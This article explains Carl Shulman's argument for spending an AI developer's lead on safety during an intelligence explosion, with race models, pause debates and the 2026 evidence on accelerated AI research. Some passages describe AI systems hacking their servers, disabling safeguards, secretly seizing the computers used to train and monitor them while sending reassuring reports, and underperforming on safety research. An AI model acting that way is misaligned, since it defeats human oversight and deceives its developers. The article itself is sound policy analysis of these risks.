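# Carl Shulman on using an AI lead for safety during an intelligence explosion

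## What does Shulman expect to happen in an intelligence explosion, and why does timing matter?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does much of the work of improving AI, so that progress speeds up sharply. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in a 1960s paper that jefftk (2026) revisits in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. Carl Shulman is a researcher who has studied the idea since the 2000s. He argues that slowing AI development is most useful late, while AI is automating AI research, and that a developer or bloc of countries well ahead of its rivals could then take extra months to work on safety.

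In 2023 Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He set out his views mainly in long interviews. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a two-part interview in June 2023, and the 80,000 Hours Podcast published another on 27 June and 5 July 2024. Shulman's advice about timing depends on a forecast of how fast AI would improve, which starts from arithmetic about research.

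### Inputs and outputs

Shulman compares how much a technology improves with how much extra research the improvement takes. His main example in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a conversation with Patel, is computer chips. The economics paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" covers a period in which the computing power that a dollar buys rose about a million-fold, while the research effort behind chips grew 18-fold. Shulman compares the 18-fold rise, which some people take as a sign that progress is slowing, with the million-fold gain. The gain is about 20 doublings and the rise in research effort is about 4.2, so each doubling of research effort went with nearly five doublings of computing per dollar.

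While people do the research, this ratio does not lead to explosive growth, because cheaper computing does not produce more chip engineers. Once AI can do the engineers' work, doubling computing power doubles the number of AI workers. The next doubling of computing power needs only about 16% more research than the last one (4.2 doublings of research effort spread over 20 doublings of computing power), so the doubled workforce finishes it in about 58% of the time. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next takes seven, then four, then a little over two.

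These figures assume that twice as many workers get twice as much done, and that nothing else runs short. Shulman grants that something else might, because any input that research needs and AI labour cannot supply would eventually become the bottleneck.

Chips are the example with the best historical data, but Shulman expects software to lead, because a better training method can run at once on every chip a company already owns, while a better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards. In 2023 he estimated that the computing needed to reach the same result was halving roughly every eight months. He also gave a reason to distrust that figure. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods, which means that some of what looks like software progress comes from buying hardware. The sceptics' best arguments in 2026 depend on this point.

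Shulman expects the intelligence explosion to begin before AI matches people at everything, around the time AI contributes about as much to research as the human staff do, raising their productivity by 50 or 100%. A 100% boost would cut the eight-month doubling time to four months. The resulting better AI might then provide a 200% boost, which by the same arithmetic would bring the doubling time under three months. AI can contribute this much despite serious weaknesses because it is cheap enough to use in bulk. Developers can ask a weak model the same question thousands of times and take the majority answer, or have it write and check millions of programming exercises to train its successor. Shulman thinks the explosion will already be far along by the time each chip can do the work of an excellent human researcher. Factories were making tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year, so the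 AI research workforce would grow from tens of thousands of people to the equivalent of hundreds of millions.

Shulman said the forecast could fail if companies raised spending to around 100 billion dollars on a training run and hired all the physicists and programmers willing to switch fields, but software progress stalled before AI could do research. Further gains would then depend on ordinary economic and population growth. He thought advanced AI was much more likely in the ten years after 2023 than in any later decade of the century, because such a rapid increase in money and people can happen only once.

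A year later, Wiblin and Harris (2024) published Shulman's answers to two common doubts in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. The first was why economic growth has stayed flat if computers are so powerful. He replied that computers have done only a small share of the economy's tasks, and that adding more arithmetic brings little when everything around it stays the same. He estimated that doubling the world's computing had historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, and expected that fraction to rise towards one as AI learned to replace workers outright. The second doubt was that extra intelligence might bring sharply declining returns, as it does in weather forecasting. Shulman replied that his argument requires very many copies of AI as good as the best people, and hardly depends on superhuman intelligence.

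### What acceleration does to a lead

A lead is the time by which one developer, country or bloc is ahead of its nearest rival. People usually measure it in months, but how much capability a month represents depends on the pace of progress. As an invented example, suppose a developer is three months ahead, and its rival follows the same path without stealing or copying anything. If capability doubles every eight months, the lead equals three-eighths of a doubling, and the leader's systems are about 1.3 times as good on whatever measure is doubling. If capability doubles every month, the same lead equals three doublings, which makes the leader's systems eight times as good.

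In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) also warn governments that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. They add that even the prospect of this could provoke international conflict.

The pace also affects how much a delay accomplishes. Suppose, again for illustration, that five doublings separate AI that is a useful research assistant from AI that could threaten human control. A three-month halt would lengthen this transition by 7.5% if each doubling took eight months (40 months in total), but by 60% if each took one month (five months in total). The critical period is this transition, the months or years when AI is taking over AI research and becoming dangerous. Spending a lead means giving up some or all of it to do safety work, and the difference between 7.5% and 60% is much of the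 reason Shulman would save it for the critical period. A lead also matters earlier, because a developer with rivals close behind has more reason to skimp on safety. Shulman modelled this pressure with Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom.

### How the forecast stands in late 2026

All this depends on whether AI research will speed up, and by 2026 there was some data on this. The AI developer Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Chan and colleagues, who include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, begin their argument with that increase. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

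Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of such readings, replied that handing tasks to AI is very different from speeding up progress. Narayanan observed that AI already writes nearly all the code at software companies. They ship somewhat faster, but the benefit to users is unclear and they still need their engineers. On Anthropic's own scale, the share of work at the highest level of automation was still zero. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task. People would still do the hard-to-formalise work between tasks, and that work would continue to determine how fast progress goes.

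The best test so far of whether progress itself has sped up came in November. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Taken at face value, these figures mean that AI raised the pace of improvement by about 80%, which is within the 50 to 100% range that Shulman had said to look for three years earlier.

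Taking the estimate at face value is generous, though. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. At 1.4, AI's own contribution would be only about a third if the 80% share still held. Well-defined tasks are also where Narayanan would expect AI to do best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. In a companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold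 for automated research.

A speed-up in AI progress does not necessarily lead to further speed-ups. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) applied Shulman's kind of ratio to software. Their ratio, r, is the number of times AI software doubles in power for each doubling of the total research effort devoted to it so far. They assume that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last, and if it is below 1, progress slows down, which they call a fizzle.

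Eth and Davidson drew on estimates of r from several areas of computing. The central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4; it was 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Allowing for kinds of progress that these figures miss, Eth and Davidson arrived at a best guess between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical progress took place while researchers had more and more chips to experiment on, a concern Shulman had raised in 2023. The tipping point falls well inside this lower range, but they still judged a self-feeding loop plausible. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modeled a loop that sustains itself only if AI improves fast enough in two ways. It has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and it has to do the tasks it already handles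 with less computing. The trend in capability looks sufficient and the trend in efficiency is borderline, so the loop sustained itself in 49% of simulations.

Training time is another constraint, because a leading model takes months to train however many AI researchers are waiting for the result. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, another Forethought paper, contains a mathematical argument that truly runaway growth is impossible unless the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Eth and Davidson think it could shrink. For instance, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could be used to train a model ten times larger in one-third of the time.

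The futurist Ramez Naam makes the most damaging objection, because it concerns the strength of the loop and would hold even if AI did all the research. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that returns are diminishing sharply despite AI's impressive numbers, and that merely keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He also saw no sign of acceleration in September 2026. METR's findings five weeks later count against that claim, though a doubling of pace is far from a runaway. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

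Patel, who by then was arguing for superintelligence by 2030, answered several objections in November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026). One was that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure, which no machine can do by maximising a score. Patel replied that the field already has plenty of good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Another objection was that progress depends on data from human experts. In response, Patel cited a study he had helped to fund, which found that better data explained more of the progress in basic model training since 2019 than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which are the work of machine-learning researchers. He expects AIs that do such research to make as much progress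 in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. These are decent reasons to think that AI can do the research, but they don't change Naam's figure, since a fully automated laboratory can still run into diminishing returns.

A better answer to Naam on Shulman's behalf is that the timing argument doesn't need a self-sustaining loop. Eth and Davidson worked through a fizzle with r at 0.7. They assumed, for illustration, that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, yet software still becomes about 30 times more powerful in under a year. In the first three months, a three-month lead would be worth a little over two doublings, compared with three-eighths of a doubling at the old pace of one every eight months. So even if Naam is right about the loop, a lead would still be unusually valuable just after automation. Narayanan's view is a bigger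 problem for Shulman's argument, because if human work keeps setting the pace throughout, there may be no short period worth saving a lead for.

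## Why would rivals cut corners on safety, and how does a lead help?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. The Future of Humanity Institute released it as a technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. It predates Shulman's interview with Patel by almost ten years and does not describe an intelligence explosion, since AI progress does not accelerate in the model and no AI does research. Armstrong and colleagues assume only that the first true AI will be powerful enough to make winning very valuable, then work out how much safety a team would give up to win.

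### The model

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI and is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, μ. Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with s = 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

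Every team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, the amount by which a team prefers its own safe success to a rival's. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity and leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

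Enmity can be high even between rivals who don't hate each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, trace it to existing rivalries and to technology so powerful that losing the race would endanger the loser. They suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain. Even bitter enemies are unlikely to skimp much on the safety of a new fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm.

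### What a lead buys

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by setting its own safety below s − D. Winning that way is worth at most s − D to the rival, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the rival values that success at 1 − e. The rival therefore gains nothing by undercutting as long as

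s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (D/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5. The leader can choose complete safety once its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

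The rival's willingness to take risks limits how safe the leader can be, even though the rival never wins in this model. In equilibrium (a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own), the rival's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. When D = 0.2 and e = 0.4, the rival's safety is 0.3, which brings the two scores level, with the leader just winning. If the leader were any more cautious, it would lose to a team running a 70% risk of disaster.

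D is the leader's capability gap divided by the capability it would give up for complete safety. As a rough conversion into time, a leader three months ahead would have D = 0.2 if full precautions took fifteen months. Faster progress would not raise D by itself, because three months would represent a larger gap in capability but fifteen months of precautions would also mean giving up more capability. On this reading, a lead of fixed length allows more safety during an intelligence explosion only if safety work also gets faster or enmity falls.

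### Skill, numbers and knowledge

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. When μ is close to zero, skimping decides everything and every team takes no precautions at all. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge, and their formulas give these chances of disaster:

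| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every column, risk falls when enmity falls or skill matters more. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. In that situation only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

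Total ignorance is the safest state because a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell when taking a risk would be worthwhile. If it lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But its risk also rises by the same small amount in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought this ignorance was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

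A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. With two teams and maximal enmity, this is half its capability, so a weak team takes large risks. Those risks lead to disaster only if a weak team wins, which requires every team to be weak. If capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks when its closest rival is nearly as strong. Close races are more common than races in which every team is weak, particularly when μ is large. With two teams, doubling an already large μ cuts the risk of disaster to a quarter if capabilities are private, but only to about half if they are public.

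Public knowledge can also lower the risk, as in the second row of the table, where enmity is moderate and the risk falls from 56% to 42%. This is because a leader that can see it is comfortably ahead has no reason to cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested more sharing where both skill differences and enmity are low, and more secrecy where either is high. They preferred to reduce enmity directly, through trust, joint projects and mergers between teams.

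Their model leaves out much of what would matter in a real race. Each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can respond when a rival slows down, or later punish one that cheats. No government sets a minimum level of safety. Capability is fixed, so nobody can steal it, even though a leak that halved the lead in the earlier example would cut the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.25. Everyone knows exactly how much risk each safety level carries, whereas a real leader that wrongly believed its precautions were complete would see no reason to use the rest of its lead for safety.

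### Which conclusions survive

The warning about knowledge is the least secure of the results. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck by adding "decisiveness", a measure of how reliably a better score wins. When luck plays no part, their model gives the same D/e rule. When luck does matter, cutting corners gives a less certain advantage, and two closely matched states that can see each other's strength raise their safety quickly as luck becomes more important. In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6, on a scale that starts at 0 for pure luck and has no upper limit.

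Their example of danger from private knowledge is the American missile build-up of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows how a false belief about being behind can drive a race, though it doesn't test the model's numbers.

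Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 American planners knew enough to forecast how long the work would take. If AI follows the same pattern, knowledge of rivals' capabilities would be most dangerous near the end of the race, which is when Shulman would later want rivals to be open with each other.

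The results on enmity and the number of competitors have held up better. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work. With more firms in the race, a larger share of resources went to speed and the risk of catastrophe was higher. Above a certain number of firms, they all kept racing even though each expected AGI to do more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

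Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can push firms to release AI too early, but that a firm may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. Still, by November 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) could treat competitive underinvestment in safety as established and focus on measuring the pressure to race during an AI takeoff.

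In other models, where the laggard has more options, a larger lead doesn't always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models how states decide whether to use a technology before they have learned to control it. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise that work as finding that a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high.

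Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a related result for two states that must either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe's harm to exceed the benefit of winning safely. In a winner-takes-all race where the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both sides made the same choice, their formulas imply that the leader will pause, even against a racing rival, once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard won't pause until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard races, which they call Subversion. A lead makes the leader more careful in this model, but its pause also gives the laggard a chance to get ahead.

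*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence from human behaviour. Participants played a game in pairs, repeatedly choosing between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves had a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it.

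This only loosely fits the idea that a lead encourages caution. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses failed, and the effect of being ahead came from a later exploratory analysis. It was barely significant in one version and not significant in another. The setback also harmed only one player, whereas an AI disaster would harm everyone.

### Races that unfold over time

Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can have a reason to hold back, because racing would put future cooperation at risk. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose in each round whether to accelerate AGI development. Suppose each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the threat can restrain both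 countries, provided that they are better off in the meantime when neither races than when both do. As arrival becomes more likely, they have less future cooperation to lose and more to gain from accelerating. The model keeps the chance of arrival constant, but its formula suggests that an agreement based on this threat would weaken as the critical period approached. Each country would also need to be able to detect cheating.

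*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until each decides to stop for good. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they will not go beyond the point at which either would stop if its rival did, because one firm can safely stop there knowing that the other will see it and follow. If detection is too slow, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection isn't always better, because when firms only partly trust each other to be rational, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. The 2013 warning was about knowing a rival's capability, so it is a poor argument against monitoring whether a rival has stopped.

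*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) comes closest to a formal account of using a lead for safety. In its model, firms can pause and restart AI development while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the most advanced AI gets ahead of that knowledge. In what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is moderate, either racing or pacing can be stable, and when it is high, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

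The 2013 model leaves out the risk that AI already beyond the safe level keeps creating while the leader pauses. A pause of a given length is therefore safer if it starts earlier. But pausing may bring larger benefits than it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A leader that moved staff and computing power to safety research during the pause could shorten the wait.

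## When should a leader slow down, and how should it use the time?

Shulman would have a leader slow down during the critical period and hardly at all before it. He gave his reasons near the end of his 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. The main one is that a month of delay does more good when AI is more powerful and changing faster. During the critical period an AI might hack the servers it runs on and disable the safeguards around it, and the developer might have only two months for the alignment work that would prevent this. Shulman thinks having six months or two years instead could make an enormous difference.

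He also expects more political support for slowing down once AI has shown spectacular abilities, though his remarks elsewhere make this less certain. In a reply to Wiblin's (2023) forum post, *I'm interviewing Carl Shulman*, he wrote that visible progress such as ChatGPT strengthens both the fear of an AI disaster and the fear of falling behind. Most government action by then, such as restricting chip exports, came from the fear of falling behind. He doubted that public unease alone would stop AI if leaders thought the unease was mistaken and expected AI to greatly improve the economy. He thought the advice governments got from experts they trusted mattered most. Late evidence will therefore help only if it convinces those experts that AI is dangerous as well as powerful.

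Shulman's other reason is that if only the most worried companies pause, the least worried ones gain influence, and the same goes for countries. The side that pauses also gives up time it could have used later.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and many others signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed the statement but not the letter, and Shulman also supported only the statement.

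He objected that the letter covered only the training of large models, so companies and countries could keep building chip factories and data centres. He later added that the letter was nominally global but in practice applied only to the leading American laboratory, while Chinese developers could continue catching up. A leader four months ahead that paused alone for six months would have ended up two months behind.

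Even if such a pause did some good, Shulman would put it far down the list of things to ask of governments. As Wiblin restated the argument, people who worry about AI have limited political capital, so they should favour measures that reduce risk a lot without greatly annoying everyone else. A six-month moratorium, he said, would infuriate people who want AI's benefits soon and would do little for safety. Shulman agreed, and preferred intensive alignment research and giving governments the ability to stop companies from cutting corners disastrously. He said he might feel differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers.

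Wiblin's question came from a comment Shulman had left under a post about pauses. Wiblin didn't name the post, but it was probably *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), because a participant in the 2023 thread asked about Shulman's exchange with Katja Grace, and Shulman referred to "the comment" in his reply. Grace argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly, even though they were happy to attempt equally ambitious technical projects. She had already listed getting as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stopping for safety work among the reasons she had heard for not slowing AI down.

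Shulman answered that most AI companies and their staff didn't take the risk seriously and spent almost nothing on reducing it. A company unwilling to give up a tiny share of its profits for safety was unlikely to give up the technology. He thought it would be easier to get companies to open their models to safety testers, or to pay for research that could demonstrate the danger convincingly.

### How much delay a lead allows

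Suppose the critical period takes two months at full speed, and a rival is four months behind the leader and moving at full speed. The rival enters the period four months after the leader and finishes it two months later, so the leader can take six months and still finish at the same time. If the leader had already used three months of its lead on an early pause, it could take only three months.

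Leaks shorten the available time. Suppose the leader spreads its work evenly over the six months, and a spy copies everything after three months, when the leader is halfway through. The rival now has half of a two-month job left and can finish at the end of the fourth month. The leader has to return to full speed immediately to finish at the same time.

Finishing level with a rival that has taken no precautions is also a poor result. A leader has to keep some of its lead if it wants time to use its safer AI for defence or to persuade the rival to stop.

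In the second half of his 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman said that a country a year or two ahead has more room to hold back than private companies within months of each other. Each company can reason that if it holds back, a competitor will take the same risk and collect the profit. The country could, for example, put off building a robot army that might later overthrow it, without fear that a rival would build one first. In 2024 he hoped that a leading bloc could spend six months, or 12 or more, on work that would get only two months in a close race.

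### Whether the delay is worth its cost

Even when there are no rivals, delaying advanced AI could mean losing lives it would have saved. In the discussion under Grace's essay, Shulman noted that more than 60 million people die every year and that aligned AI could prevent almost all of those deaths. If AI prevented all of them from the day it arrived, which is a generous assumption, a delay of one to three years would lead to 60 to 180 million deaths. A 10% risk of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Averting that risk would therefore prevent more than four times as many expected deaths as a three-year delay would cause, even without counting future generations.

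This assumes that the delay removes the whole risk. If three years only cut the risk from 10% to 9%, the delay would save 80 million lives in expectation and lose up to 180 million. On these figures, each year of delay has to reduce the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point to break even. A delay that let a reckless rival finish first might not reduce the risk at all.

Bostrom also argues for weighing the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, against its risks. In his simplest model, where the only choice is whether to build it, even a 96% chance of catastrophe is acceptable. More realistic versions can favour waiting longer and taking less risk. Shulman proposes building it somewhat later, so the 96% figure isn't an argument against him. The problem for his proposal is that a 10% risk may justify years of delay, while a company with a four-month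 lead can delay only four months before losing its lead.

### What the time is for

Extra months help only if the leader uses them differently. As an invented example, suppose a developer normally puts 10% of its staff and computing power into safety and 90% into making AI more capable. Over a two-month critical period, that comes to 0.2 months of its full effort on safety and 1.8 on capability. If the capability work always takes the same total effort, putting a larger share into safety lengthens the period as follows:

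| Share of effort on safety | Length of critical period | Safety work, in months of full effort | Lead used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months | 0.2 | None |
| 50% | 3.6 months | 1.8 | 1.6 months |
| 70% | 6 months | 4.2 | 4 months |
| 90% | 18 months | 16.2 | 16 months |

A four-month lead lets this developer do 21 times as much safety work as it would have done by default. Putting half its effort into safety gives nine times the default amount and uses less than half the lead. Keeping 90% on safety for the whole period would require a lead of more than a year, but the developer could do so for a few weeks at a dangerous moment. The gain in actual safety would be smaller than these multiples, because some experiments take a fixed time and people have to study the results.

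A leader can also choose slower but safer methods. For example, it can split research into small tasks for many copies of a weaker model that it understands well, instead of giving the whole project to its strongest system. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that a temporary pause might let developers use algorithms that are two to ten times slower. In the example above, a threefold slowdown would use up the four-month lead, and a tenfold slowdown would extend the critical period to 20 months.

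AIs would do much of the safety work, so people would have to check research they could not have produced themselves. Shulman thinks this is possible because checking an argument can be easier than finding it. He told 80,000 Hours that a weaker AI might cross-examine a stronger one under rules that make lying difficult, such as registering hypotheses in advance and filming experiments. He was discussing how one country could examine another's AI, but a developer could apply similar rules to its own AI. Such rules would probably work better for proofs and experiments than for matters of judgement, such as whether a set of tests covers everything that could go wrong.

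Much of Shulman's hope depends on this late work. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from human governments by force or deception, at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. In the 2000s he might have said 10%, partly because he had hoped for another 40 or 50 years to prepare. One reason he isn't more pessimistic is that developers will build weaker systems before they reach dangerous AI, and the worst motives may develop only late in that process. By then, AI may be able to help researchers design harder tests and better ways to detect deception.

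This help could be worth less than it appears. As another invented example, suppose that AIs do safety research only two-thirds as well as the developer believes, because they either lack the ability or hold back. The 4.2 months of safety work in the table would then be worth 2.8. That loss wouldn't cancel the benefit of the lead, but a developer that didn't notice it might speed up again too soon. Waiting for stronger models has a drawback, because each new one may have faults that researchers didn't see in its predecessor.

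### The case for slowing now

Irving thinks governments should slow AI development now, and that ideally they would have started earlier. He told Reed in June 2026 that superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, though it might take 10 to 20. He also supports last-minute pauses, so he disagrees with Shulman mainly about whether to wait until then to slow down.

Irving expects AI to change in important ways when it becomes more capable than the people supervising it, and all the evidence so far comes from weaker systems. He doubts that good behaviour will automatically carry over. At Google DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a model that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but would write racist poems. Developers can notice a failure like that and try again,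 but they might not get a second chance with superintelligence.

A leader waiting for the right moment to slow down could miss it, and Shulman's own account of a takeover makes this worry more serious. He told Patel that people could lose control early, without knowing it, if AIs took over the computers on which they are trained and monitored. Developers would keep receiving reassuring reports and go on building whatever the AIs needed. They would see no reason to slow down, and by then slowing down might not help.

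This doesn't show that a month now is worth more than a month later, because current models are even further from superintelligence than the ones that will follow. An early pause does more good if useful research can proceed without the strongest models. Irving co-founded a non-profit, Resolution, to try some of this research. It uses mathematics and small-scale experiments to study problems that arise when AI exceeds human level. He also thinks a halt to training would do less harm than people fear, since society could spend ten years learning to make better use of existing models.

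Another objection is that the lead may be too short to be worth saving. A company two weeks ahead can add only two weeks to the critical period. Irving prefers coordination, and thinks that agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow AI substantially. Negotiation is easier to arrange among so few people, but they are rivals, and each has reason to fear that another will cheat.

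A unilateral pause might encourage rivals to slow down too. Grace illustrated this possibility with a two-player game in which building AI uses up 1 unit and has a 50% chance of destroying everything, in which case each player loses 10. If they survive, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. If the rival builds, a player loses 6 on average by building and 10 by holding back. If the rival holds back, a player loses 1 on average by building and nothing by holding back. Each player therefore does best by copying the other.

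But if the chance of destruction is below 45%, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. Shulman's one in four is well below that. Grace invented the payoffs, so the threshold isn't a forecast, but it shows why restraint may not spread unless leaders think the danger is very high.

Shulman thinks a rival is unlikely to respond to a pause by pausing too, though it might. He partly agrees that a rival copying the leader would slow down when the leader stopped, but he still expects the gap to close, with most of the slowdown coming early, when it does less good. He compares a unilateral pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China keep theirs, although he supports smaller unilateral cuts that leave a deterrent.

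The plan to slow down later can also become an excuse for racing today. A company that wants a lead to use for safety has a reason to speed up, and so do its rivals. If they all speed up equally, the critical period arrives sooner and nobody gains a lead. Shulman described a related danger to Patel: even under government safety rules, people could cite the threat of future competition to justify standards that are too low. He wants governments to restrain the race, but a company's promise to slow down later means little if it depends on governments doing that.

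By the end of 2026, the two sides may have been arguing for slowing down at nearly the same time. METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was already in the range Shulman had given for the start of an intelligence explosion. If that estimate is right, his argument may favour slowing down soon. Delaying only the release of a model would not be enough, because a company that still uses the model internally to speed up its research has not given up any of its lead.

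## What does Shulman want governments to do, at home and with each other?

In his second interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman ranked three ways the critical period could go. He thinks the best would be an international deal that controls the pace of AI progress. Without a deal, he would prefer a race between large blocs of countries in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend extra months on safety and on preventing a coup. The worst would be a very close race between companies, which he called "a corporate free-for-all".

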